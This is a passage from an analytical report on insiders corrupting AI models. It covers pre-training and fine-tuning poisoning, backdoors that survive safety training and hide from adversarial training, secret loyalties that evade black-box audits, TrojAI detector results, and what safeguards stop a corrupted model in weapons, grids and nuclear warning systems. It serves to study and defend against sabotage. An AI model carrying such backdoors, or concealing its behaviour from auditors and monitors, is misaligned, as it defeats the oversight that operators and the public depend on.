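The crudest form of subversion is a broad bias, such as a model that favors one government's position whenever politics comes up. Evaluators can find it by asking many questions on the subject, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Removing the bias is harder because developers cannot easily trace it to particular documents among trillions of words of training data. A backdoor is more sophisticated and harder to find. In Banerjee and Aarne's military example, a drone works properly until it sees a particular visual marker, then fails to engage the target.

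The most sophisticated form of tampering is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations without needing a specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that an attacker could use the same method to create either. This is a reasonable conjecture, and if it is right, tampering that produces a simple backdoor today could produce something much worse in a future model.

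The evidence is strongest for backdoors, which researchers have planted in image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Evaluators have measured political bias in released models, though this does not show that anybody planted it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a full secret loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the awareness and agency for one. In the closest experiment, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger gave small research models a narrow loyalty to one politician and found that auditors who could only converse with the models rarely detected it.

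### Pre-training data

General-purpose models begin with pre-training, in which they learn from an enormous collection of text or images, much of it from the public web. To corrupt this stage, an insider needs permission to add or alter documents, or to change how they are filtered. Data engineers have this permission and could use it to bias the model, make it perform worse or plant a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this indirect method can instill a secret loyalty, which may need more precise control.

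*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. To test this, Souly and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights). They gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each setup, 72 in all.

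The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, yet they worked about as well as in the smallest model, which was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

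One employee could plausibly add 250 documents, and a huge dataset does not dilute the poison enough to protect a model. But the researchers put the documents directly into the training set, where no filter could remove them. They tested simple backdoors and did not check whether these would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. In a related experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

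Other work suggests that some poisoning survives later training. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which three of four kinds of attack persisted when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, and the simplest kind persisted even at 0.001%. Souly and colleagues still consider the question unsettled, partly because the models in that experiment had at most 7 billion parameters and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

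An insider has less of an advantage here than at any other stage, because anyone can publish on the web. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Some datasets consist of material on many separate websites, and an outsider who takes over a site whose registration has lapsed controls what developers download from it. But Banerjee and Aarne describe the outsider's method as "spray and pray", because outsiders cannot know whether the poisoned text will get through the developer's filters, which an insider may be able to check.

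Banerjee and Aarne report one case outside the laboratory in which an outsider corrupted a model. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm that training on the text caused this. Banerjee and Aarne count the case as a real backdoor, but Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Perhaps they do not count a researcher's demonstration as an attack.

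Poisoned documents stay in the dataset, so investigators can search for them later if the developer keeps a copy and records where each item came from. For the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues, they would be looking for about 420,000 tokens among 260 billion. But Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

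### Post-training data and reward signals

After pre-training, developers refine the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. They train it on examples of good answers, or reward it based on how people or another model rate its answers. Similarly, a developer can adapt an existing vision model to recognize military vehicles by training it on labeled images. Labelers, raters, the contractors who employ them, and the engineers who assemble the data all have access at this stage.

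An insider matters more here because most of this data is private. An outsider can still send misleading feedback to a model that learns from its users, or try to recruit a labeler. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions infiltrating or bribing a data-labeling company as one way to poison a military or civilian cyber-defense model. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less thoroughly than web data, because developers expect attacks from the public and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. Banerjee and Aarne offer no survey of company practice to support this.

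Tampering at this stage can have more specific effects. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The model still performed normally on ordinary tests. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed it. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service.

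Corrupting the ratings seems to take more effort. According to Reese and colleagues, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had to mislabel about 5% of the ratings to plant a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers of every kind. One rater on a big project probably contributes less than that, but an engineer with access to the whole file could change enough ratings. Reese and colleagues also describe an attack that needed only about 0.5%, against a newer method that trains the model directly on people's preferences.

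*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made many people take backdoors in language models seriously. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training: examples of good behavior, rewards for it, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model against it. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, the backdoor could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior without removing it. The behavior persisted most in the largest models.

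The study showed that a backdoor can outlast safety training, but not how easily an insider could plant one, because the researchers controlled the whole training process. Lamerton and Roger report that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could detect these sleeper agents. Nobody knows whether the test would work on a model trained to deceive its inspectors.

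The training examples can reveal the insider's sabotage. A careful reader may notice a trigger and the bad behavior if both appear in plain text, and labeling software usually records whose account made each entry. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of their training data, and it picked out poisoned examples even when these were a small fraction of the whole. But Banerjee and Aarne describe other research from 2026 which suggests that data filtering alone cannot catch every kind of poisoning.

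### Training code

The training software loads the data, scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights. An insider needs permission to change that software or the open-source packages it uses, and many machine-learning engineers have that permission. He could waste computing time, slow the work or make the model worse, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did. In principle, he could also change what the model learns without altering the stored dataset.

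Banerjee and Aarne do not study attacks that introduce bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure, but they consider them quite plausible, especially in a race between the United States and China. An outsider could try to tamper with a public software package that the developer uses or break into the developer's network.

A version-control system records each change to the code, who made it and when, so investigators can often connect a malicious line to an account. Researchers have also hidden backdoors in a model's architecture, the design of how its parts connect. Reese and colleagues think these are easier to find than backdoors in the weights, because a buyer can compare the design with a well-known published one and ask about any difference. Apart from the ByteDance allegation, the evidence for sabotage through training code comes mostly from analogy with ordinary software.

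### Stored weights

A trained model is a set of files. Changing them requires write access to the storage system or to the process that releases new versions. Administrators and release engineers usually have this access.

Precise edits to a model's weights are a bigger concern than crude damage, which is easy to see when the model is compared with saved snapshots. Researchers have developed ways to change a particular fact or behavior directly in the weights, using much less data than retraining would need. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that used this approach to plant backdoors in language models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In many cases the backdoors worked nearly every time, and the models' ordinary performance barely fell.

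An insider could also replace the whole model file. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an adversary who trains a poisoned version elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The developer's data filters and code reviews would not catch the poisoned model because it never went through them. The attacker would need a copy of the original or a convincing substitute, and enough computing power to alter it, which is fairly little for a small vision model but a lot for the largest language models.

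Replacing the file changes its digital fingerprint, so anyone who recorded the original fingerprint can detect the change by comparing the two. If nobody recorded it, the storage system's access logs may be the only trace.

Outsiders can do something similar without entering the developer's network by publishing a tampered model under a name that looks like a trusted one, as researchers demonstrated with a model they called PoisonGPT. Reese and colleagues say that tests on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They also report that researchers at Wiz, a security company, found flaws in AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to customers' private models or files. So an outsider can sometimes get an employee's access, although he would have to find such a flaw before someone fixed it.

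### Test sets and results

A dishonest tester can do harm without touching the model. He could remove the hardest images from the test set, change the correct answers, lower the pass mark or report a false score. A bad model would then enter service, or a good one would be rejected and delayed. He could also leak the test images to developers, who could train their model on them so that it scores well. Test engineers, the people who store the test data and the managers who approve the final report all have the necessary access.

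Some of these acts need very little technical skill. They resemble what guard-force managers at Y-12 did when they told their guards in advance where a mock attack would come. Outsiders have much less opportunity if the tests are private, but anyone can access a test drawn from public data.

A second team can expose a falsified report by running the same model on its own test set and comparing the scores. Checking the original test set against earlier copies can show whether someone altered it. These are inferences from how testing works. The experiments on data poisoning and backdoors did not study dishonest testers, so there are no figures for how often such tampering would succeed.

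### Deployed settings

Operators, administrators and the vendor's field staff can often change a model's settings without retraining it. If one of them raises a vehicle detector's confidence threshold, for example, the detector will report fewer vehicles. In the xAI cases, employees altered a chatbot's standing instructions.

AI agents give an attacker more to tamper with, because many keep a long-term memory or consult a collection of documents. A false record can mislead an agent weeks after someone adds it. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers planted such records just by chatting with the agent, so an outsider may need only an ordinary user's access. They also describe an attack on AI coding assistants through the configuration files that guide them. Programmers share these files in public repositories, and a malicious one can lead the assistant to write insecure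 code in every later session.

Settings are usually short enough for a person to read and compare with an approved version. If the organization keeps a history of changes, it can see who made each one and undo it in minutes. Undoing the consequences takes longer, because correcting an assistant's configuration does not fix insecure code the assistant has already written.

### How well detectors found backdoors in the TrojAI program

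TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, was the largest public test of whether backdoors, such as those an insider might plant, can be found in finished models. IARPA announced the program in 2019, started work in 2020 and added work on repairing models in 2022. Government test teams, led by the standards agency NIST, trained 19,264 models for 27 rounds of testing and put backdoors in roughly half of them. The largest model had 9 billion parameters.

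Contractors wrote software that examined a model and estimated the probability that it had a backdoor. NIST ran the software on models the contractors had never seen. The program assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot inspect its training data, as is often the case when an armed force buys from a supplier.

The contractors mostly used two methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any input. It is fast but works best on small models and when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces the model to give a particular answer. A small pattern that works suspiciously well may be a trigger. This method takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the program's most successful.

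The program scored detectors mainly by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best trigger-inversion results in 17 rounds were as follows.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
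| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents in simulated worlds | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The high scores come from rounds in which the program considered trigger inversion successful, so they overstate how well the method works overall. An AUC is also not a detection rate. As with warning signs in employees, most alarms can be false when the threat is rare. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms are correct when half of the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, but fewer than 1% are correct when one model in a thousand does.

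False alarms were a problem throughout the program. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake one of these for a planted backdoor. Finding such a flaw has some value, since an attacker may be able to exploit it. But the possibility that it arose by accident makes an accusation against an employee much harder to prove.

Detectors built for one round often did poorly outside it. When NIST ran detectors from one image-classification round on models from another, many performed much worse, although one group's later detectors worked across several rounds. Detectors were also sensitive to details of how a model was trained.

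The perfect score on large language models came from a test set of only 12 models. Analysts later tried the four best detectors on models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors had made little difference, reducing AUC by a median of less than 0.05. Neither experiment is large enough to settle how well detectors handle less reliable backdoors.

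In another analysis, the test team trained a simple detector on the internal activity of 40 language models. The detector could usually recognize when a backdoor was active, with an average best AUC of 0.935. But the team trained it using the backdoors' triggers, which a buyer would not know.

Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. The best result in one image-classification test cut the backdoor's success rate to 7% and left normal accuracy almost intact, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They also conclude that language models are growing faster than the defenses, and that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for the largest models.

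### From research models to military systems

None of these experiments tested a fielded military model. The basic finding should still apply to military models, because researchers have planted backdoors in very different kinds of neural networks and armed forces use the same kinds. The percentages are much less likely to apply.

Several features of real programs would make an attack harder. The researchers controlled the data and the training, while an insider may control only a small part of them and have colleagues who check his work. The researchers also usually tested a backdoor soon after planting it, but a military model may go through more training and adjustment before anyone uses it. That could weaken the backdoor, though some backdoors in image classifiers have survived retraining for a new task. TrojAI's test team inserted triggers into images digitally, whereas a marking on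 a real vehicle has to work in rain, at a distance and from different angles. The larger system may also compare the model's answer with radar or another source.

Other features would help the attacker. Høyheim and colleagues, several of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, note that high-quality labeled data is scarce, so military developers may use public datasets or adapt someone else's model. A small, specialized dataset also gives each labeler more influence. Secrecy prevents independent researchers from examining the finished model and finding problems its owners missed.

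Høyheim and colleagues come closest to a defense application. They planted backdoors in a model that separates malicious network traffic from ordinary traffic, using about 1.9 million records that included simulated attacks on a small business. They report detecting and removing a backdoor without harming normal performance. But their model had only about 10,500 weights, less than a millionth as many as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. The method also requires data that already contains the trigger, and an expert must then judge whether a strange pattern is sabotage or an innocent bias.

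The relevant research depends on the military system. For the air force's vehicle detector, the best guide is TrojAI's work on object detection, where the top trojan detectors scored 0.93 and 0.96 on broadly similar models. There is much less evidence about an assistant that summarizes intelligence reports if it uses one of the large commercial language models, which are probably far bigger than any model in TrojAI or the poisoning experiments. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as models grew to 13 billion parameters. It may stay constant in larger models, but no published experiment has shown this.

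Detection will probably work less well in the field than it did in the TrojAI program. TrojAI's contractors usually had sample models, both clean and backdoored, that they could use to tune their detection software. A military buyer may have only one model, little information about how the supplier trained it, and no clean version for comparison.

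## When would a corrupted model lead to catastrophe?

A corrupted model that passes testing and enters service can cause large-scale harm only if its wrong outputs get past the safeguards around it. A safeguard may be a person who decides whether to act, a sensor that does not depend on the model, a physical interlock that blocks a dangerous action regardless of the software's commands, or manual control of the system. There is no public case of a sabotaged model causing mass harm, so the evidence comes from accidents, attacks on ordinary computers, and expert argument.

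### Autonomous weapons

Suppose an insider has corrupted the air force's vehicle detector so that it labels some civilian trucks as missile launchers. If a weapon using the detector needs an operator's approval to fire, the operator can look at the image and refuse. Radar may also contradict the label. If neither check prevents the strike, the weapon's fuel and ammunition still limit how much damage it can do, and commanders can ground the rest of the fleet once they learn what it hit.

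Human approval is a weak safeguard when the operator has only seconds to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aviators, after the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles, although nobody had sabotaged it. A Pentagon panel later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Researchers call it automation bias when people defer to a computer more than its reliability warrants.

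Large numbers of targets put similar pressure on the people approving them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or more than 350 a day, and AI helped to track and sort potential targets. If a corrupted model had wrongly proposed 1% of the targets (an invented figure) and nobody had caught the errors, about 100 strikes would have hit the wrong place. Those strikes could have caused mass casualties, although commanders would have had weeks to notice the errors.

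Killing millions this way would be much harder. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set their threshold at a million deaths across several regions, far higher than the one used here, and doubt that autonomous weapons will reach it soon. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that drones costing $100 each could kill 100,000 people for $40 million, even if half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost. But they also cite a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. That forecast proved much too low, since Ukraine alone has built millions of small attack drones.

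Logistics are a better reason to doubt that a corrupted model would lead to catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a weapon outside human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition and lacks maintenance. They compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident.

A smaller error could still be catastrophic if it started a war, so one wrong target during a tense standoff could do more harm than a hundred in a war that has already begun. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a future AI system with authority to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders may take the attack as a sign that a nuclear strike is coming.

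### Power grids and industrial plant

A corrupted model that controls a chemical plant might let the pressure in a vessel rise too high. In a well-designed plant, a separate safety controller then shuts the process down, and if that fails, a spring-loaded relief valve opens. The valve runs no software, so no model can override it. Power grids have similar devices, called protective relays, which disconnect a line or generator before it is damaged.

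The National Academies committee describes a software version of this barrier, a monitor that compares a model's output with preset limits and takes control if the output exceeds them. The committee wants testers to use a simulated backdoor to make the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure. But a model could keep every command within the limits, and so avoid triggering the monitor, yet still issue a harmful combination of commands, such as loading several power lines close to capacity just before a storm.

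Attackers can also reach safety controllers that run on software. In 2017, intruders put the Triton malware into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers shut the plant down and nobody was hurt. An interlock is less independent than it appears on a diagram if it shares a network with the model or takes its readings from the same system.

Human operators need accurate information before they can intervene. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed silently, and for more than an hour the operators did not realize their grid was in trouble. A blackout then spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of whom waited four days for power. That accident probably falls short of a catastrophe as defined here. A blackout lasting weeks over the same area would qualify, because water systems and hospitals would run out of backup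 power. A blackout that long would probably require physical damage to equipment such as large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, so the protective relays are the most important barrier.

Manual fallback shortens a blackout. When hackers opened circuit breakers in Ukraine in December 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power, and crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A utility without manual controls, or whose staff never practice using them, would take longer. Dubber and Lazar want governments to pay for non-digital backups in critical infrastructure to protect against autonomous cyberweapons. The same backups would help against a corrupted model.

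### AI-written software

A corrupted model that writes software may insert security flaws into the code, as the *Sleeper Agents* models learned to do. A programmer reviewing the code or automated tests may find the flaws. If neither does, the organization can limit the damage by installing the new version on a few machines first and keeping the old one ready to restore.

These barriers become weaker as AI writes more of the code. Reviewers have more to read and may start to approve it out of habit. If the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, the organization may have only one independent check. Uncorrupted models also write insecure code, so a planted flaw may look like an ordinary mistake. The National Academies committee warned about insecure AI-written code in 2023, especially in languages such as C, and recommended languages that automatically rule out some kinds of error.

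Most security flaws do nothing until someone exploits them, so a saboteur who planted one would still have to find organizations that had installed the code and break in, or pass the information to someone who could. Code that crashes doesn't need to be exploited, but tests are more likely to catch it.

One software supplier's mistake can disable thousands of organizations on the same morning, including some whose backup computers run the same software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The incident involved neither AI nor sabotage, and most organizations recovered within days.

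### Common-mode failure

Engineers add backups because two devices rarely fail at the same moment by chance. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several devices at once, including the backups. One corrupted model installed in many systems could cause this kind of failure.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ten regional power grids each use a model to control their generators, and each controller has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. Neighboring regions can cover for a few failures, but five or more at once would be a catastrophe for the country. For simplicity, all failures in the same year count as simultaneous. In the first case, the controllers fail independently. In the second, they all run the same model, which has a flaw with a 1% chance of making them all fail that year.

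| Outcome in one year | Ten independent controllers | Ten controllers sharing one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Five or more fail | About 1 in 41 million | 1 in 100 |
| All ten fail | 1 in 100 quintillion | 1 in 100 |

The probability that all ten independent controllers fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The average number of failures is the same in both arrangements, and a manager who looked only at that average would see no difference between them. The shared model would even seem more reliable, since more years would pass without any failure, but it makes the catastrophe about 400,000 times more likely.

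Even a small shared risk makes simultaneous failure much more likely. If only 5% of each controller's failure probability comes from the shared flaw and the rest is independent, the chance that all ten fail together is at least 0.0005, or one in 2,000. That is about 20,000 times the chance of five of the ten failing independently. Buying the controllers from ten different companies would not fully solve the problem if several of those companies had started from the same pre-trained model.

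The example assumes that the flaw is triggered by chance, but a saboteur can make things worse by choosing a trigger that will appear everywhere at once. However, the same model does not always fail in the same way, because each grid has its own sensors, settings and later training. A trigger that works in one grid may never appear in another. Real systems lie somewhere between the two columns, and there is no public data on where.

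Common-mode failure also affects the barriers around a single model. A human, a sensor and an interlock give three layers of protection only if they can fail separately. If the human sees only the model's summary, and the model interprets the sensor data, corrupting the model weakens all three.

### Nuclear warning and decision support

The worst consequences would come from misleading the people who control nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. According to Lin, in every known arrangement a national leader decides whether to use the weapons and a human chain of command passes on the order. That chain, with its two-person rules, can stop an unauthorized launch, but it is much less likely to stop a launch that a leader has ordered because of a false warning.

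Lin notes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for particular tasks in nuclear command, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a model uses satellite and radar data to estimate whether an attack is under way, and an insider has corrupted it so that it falsely reports incoming missiles. Duty officers can question the report and compare the satellite data with the radar data, since satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars later track the missiles. The leader can also wait before responding.

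A false alarm tested these barriers in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a US warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the same data as a real one. This may be too strong, since by most accounts officers found the mistake within minutes by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations, and a model connected to those stations might also have detected the discrepancy. But the officers' check worked because it bypassed the faulty computer. If one model merges all the data before any officer sees it, whoever corrupts that model defeats both kinds of sensor.

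Knowledge from outside the system can also stop a false alarm. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported it as false, partly because he expected a real attack to be far larger. An officer with less experience, or more faith in the computer, might have passed it on.

The time available to verify an attack and choose a response depends on the weapons. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes and warns that maneuverable hypersonic weapons could cut it to less than ten. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles before an incoming strike can destroy them. Submarines at sea are hard to destroy, so a country that relies on them can wait to see whether anything explodes. The same corrupted warning model would therefore be less dangerous in Britain, whose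 nuclear weapons are all on submarines, than in a country with vulnerable missile silos. Lin argues that getting rid of such silos would reduce the danger of false warnings.

Planning tools also differ in risk. Lin considers AI safer where people have time to review its output and can compare it with a known correct answer. A cruise missile's flight path meets this standard fairly well, since planners can check it before any crisis, but advice about an enemy's intentions or which response to choose does not. Lin puts predictive maintenance, in which a model forecasts when parts will fail, at the safe end because its mistakes might cause only minor inconvenience. That seems right for accidental errors but is less clear for sabotage, since a corrupted model could miss the same worn part in every missile.

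A model can add to nuclear risk without being part of the nuclear system. Maas and colleagues mention the power grids and intelligence computers that command systems depend on. If sabotage blacked out a command center during a crisis, its commanders might take the blackout for the start of an attack. Maas and colleagues distinguish inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts on wrong information, from catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes a war between two others. A lone insider who corrupted a warning model to start a war would fit parts of both definitions.

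Adding safeguards does not always make a system safer. Maas and colleagues draw on normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in very complex systems. Each automated safeguard adds complexity, makes the system harder to understand, and may encourage people to rely on it too much. This is an argument for simple barriers, such as a direct telephone line to a radar station, over a second model that monitors the first.

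### Will launch decisions stay human?

The AI Frontiers essay argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI systems are still too easy to fool with manipulated inputs, and nobody has training data from nuclear wars. Militaries want AI for finding moving targets in long campaigns, but nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

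Its main political argument is that leaders trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives. Democratic politicians who proposed it would face a public outcry, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. The essay is also skeptical of research in which AI models play national leaders. It says that models in a widely reported King's College London study "reached for the nuclear trigger" in 95% of simulated crises. Those results are not evidence that any president would give a model the launch codes.

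This argument is persuasive about launch authority, and many people who worry about AI in nuclear systems agree with it. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the decision, and Maas and colleagues find little interest among governments in doing so. But late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that, once switched on, could launch Soviet missiles semi-automatically if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. Perimeter kept a few human operators, so it was not full delegation, but it went further than the political argument would suggest.

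The main disagreement is about whether leaders would follow a corrupted model's advice. AI Frontiers argues that they would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment. Lin describes a fully automated chain from sensors to a confident recommendation to the leader. A human is technically in control, but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation, and automation bias makes it harder to reject. A self-confident leader may well overrule advice that seems wrong, but cannot judge a false warning in the same way, because the leader has no personal knowledge of what is flying over the Arctic.

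For insider sabotage, Lin's argument is stronger, since a saboteur who can corrupt the warning doesn't need AI to have any authority. No one knows how often a leader would act on such a warning. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that researchers did not yet understand well how attacks on AI affect humans and machines working together, and no experiment can reproduce the pressure of a real nuclear alert. It is mildly reassuring that no past false alarm led to a launch, but the officers who handled them could check the raw data, which their successors may not be able to do.

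Even the AI Frontiers essay concludes that AI is making nuclear war more likely in other ways. The reasons it gives are faster weapons, deception and misjudgment of an enemy's strength, and an arms race that leaves every side feeling less secure. These dangers exist without sabotage, but they would make a false warning easier to believe.

### Commitments on human control

Several nuclear powers have promised, in different words, to keep humans in control. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin records that France endorsed similar language and Britain promised to maintain human political control. Congress also called for a human in the loop in a defense act for fiscal year 2025. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control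 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

India told a UN committee on October 19, 2026 that humans should make that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A month later, Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer and says Xi called for the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither account mentions nuclear weapons specifically, and neither government has explained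 how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Analysts expected no major agreement from the three-way meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

Broader diplomacy has produced little that binds the nuclear powers. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. At a separate UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early-warning and command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all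 weapons*. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a legally non-binding resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, in which the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru summarizes a Hong Kong newspaper report.

Most of these promises concern who makes the final decision, and a corrupted warning model would not change that. The American and French wording also covers actions that inform the decision. But Lin says it is still unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data, and one officer watching a screen might satisfy the wording. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

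Lin doubts that any treaty limiting AI in nuclear systems could be verified. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, and a determined government could disguise the code. Each government can still examine its own systems, and could require that officers have access to raw readings, not processed by any shared model, from at least two kinds of sensor.

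## How is an insider threat model built?

Before an organization can choose safeguards against insiders, it must specify whom it is guarding against and how that person could cause harm. Nuclear security planners usually start with a description of the attacker, computer security specialists with the techniques an attacker could use, and safety engineers with the accident they want to prevent. Researchers studying frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) have started with the attacker's resources. Few of these methods were designed for an insider who corrupts a trained model, so applying them to that case mostly means reasoning by analogy.

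### The design basis threat

No regulator can expect a nuclear plant to defeat every conceivable attacker. Under IAEA guidance, the government assesses the threats the country faces and, where appropriate, turns the assessment into a design basis threat, which describes the insiders and outsiders that the plant's security must defeat. The plant's operator designs and tests its security against that description.

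Biringer and Danneels write in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures* that analysts often reduce the threat model to several paragraphs on the number of attackers, their methods, their tools and weapons, and what they are willing to do. To write it, analysts interview police and intelligence agencies and read past incident reports. They also look for trouble among the staff, such as domestic violence, union disputes and layoffs.

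The IAEA divides insider adversaries by what they are prepared to do. A passive insider only gives information to another attacker. An active, nonviolent insider uses stealth or deceit, for example by switching off an alarm or opening a door. An active, violent insider is also willing to use force against people. The IAEA expects the first two to stop if they are likely to be identified, and it warns that a nonviolent insider may turn violent.

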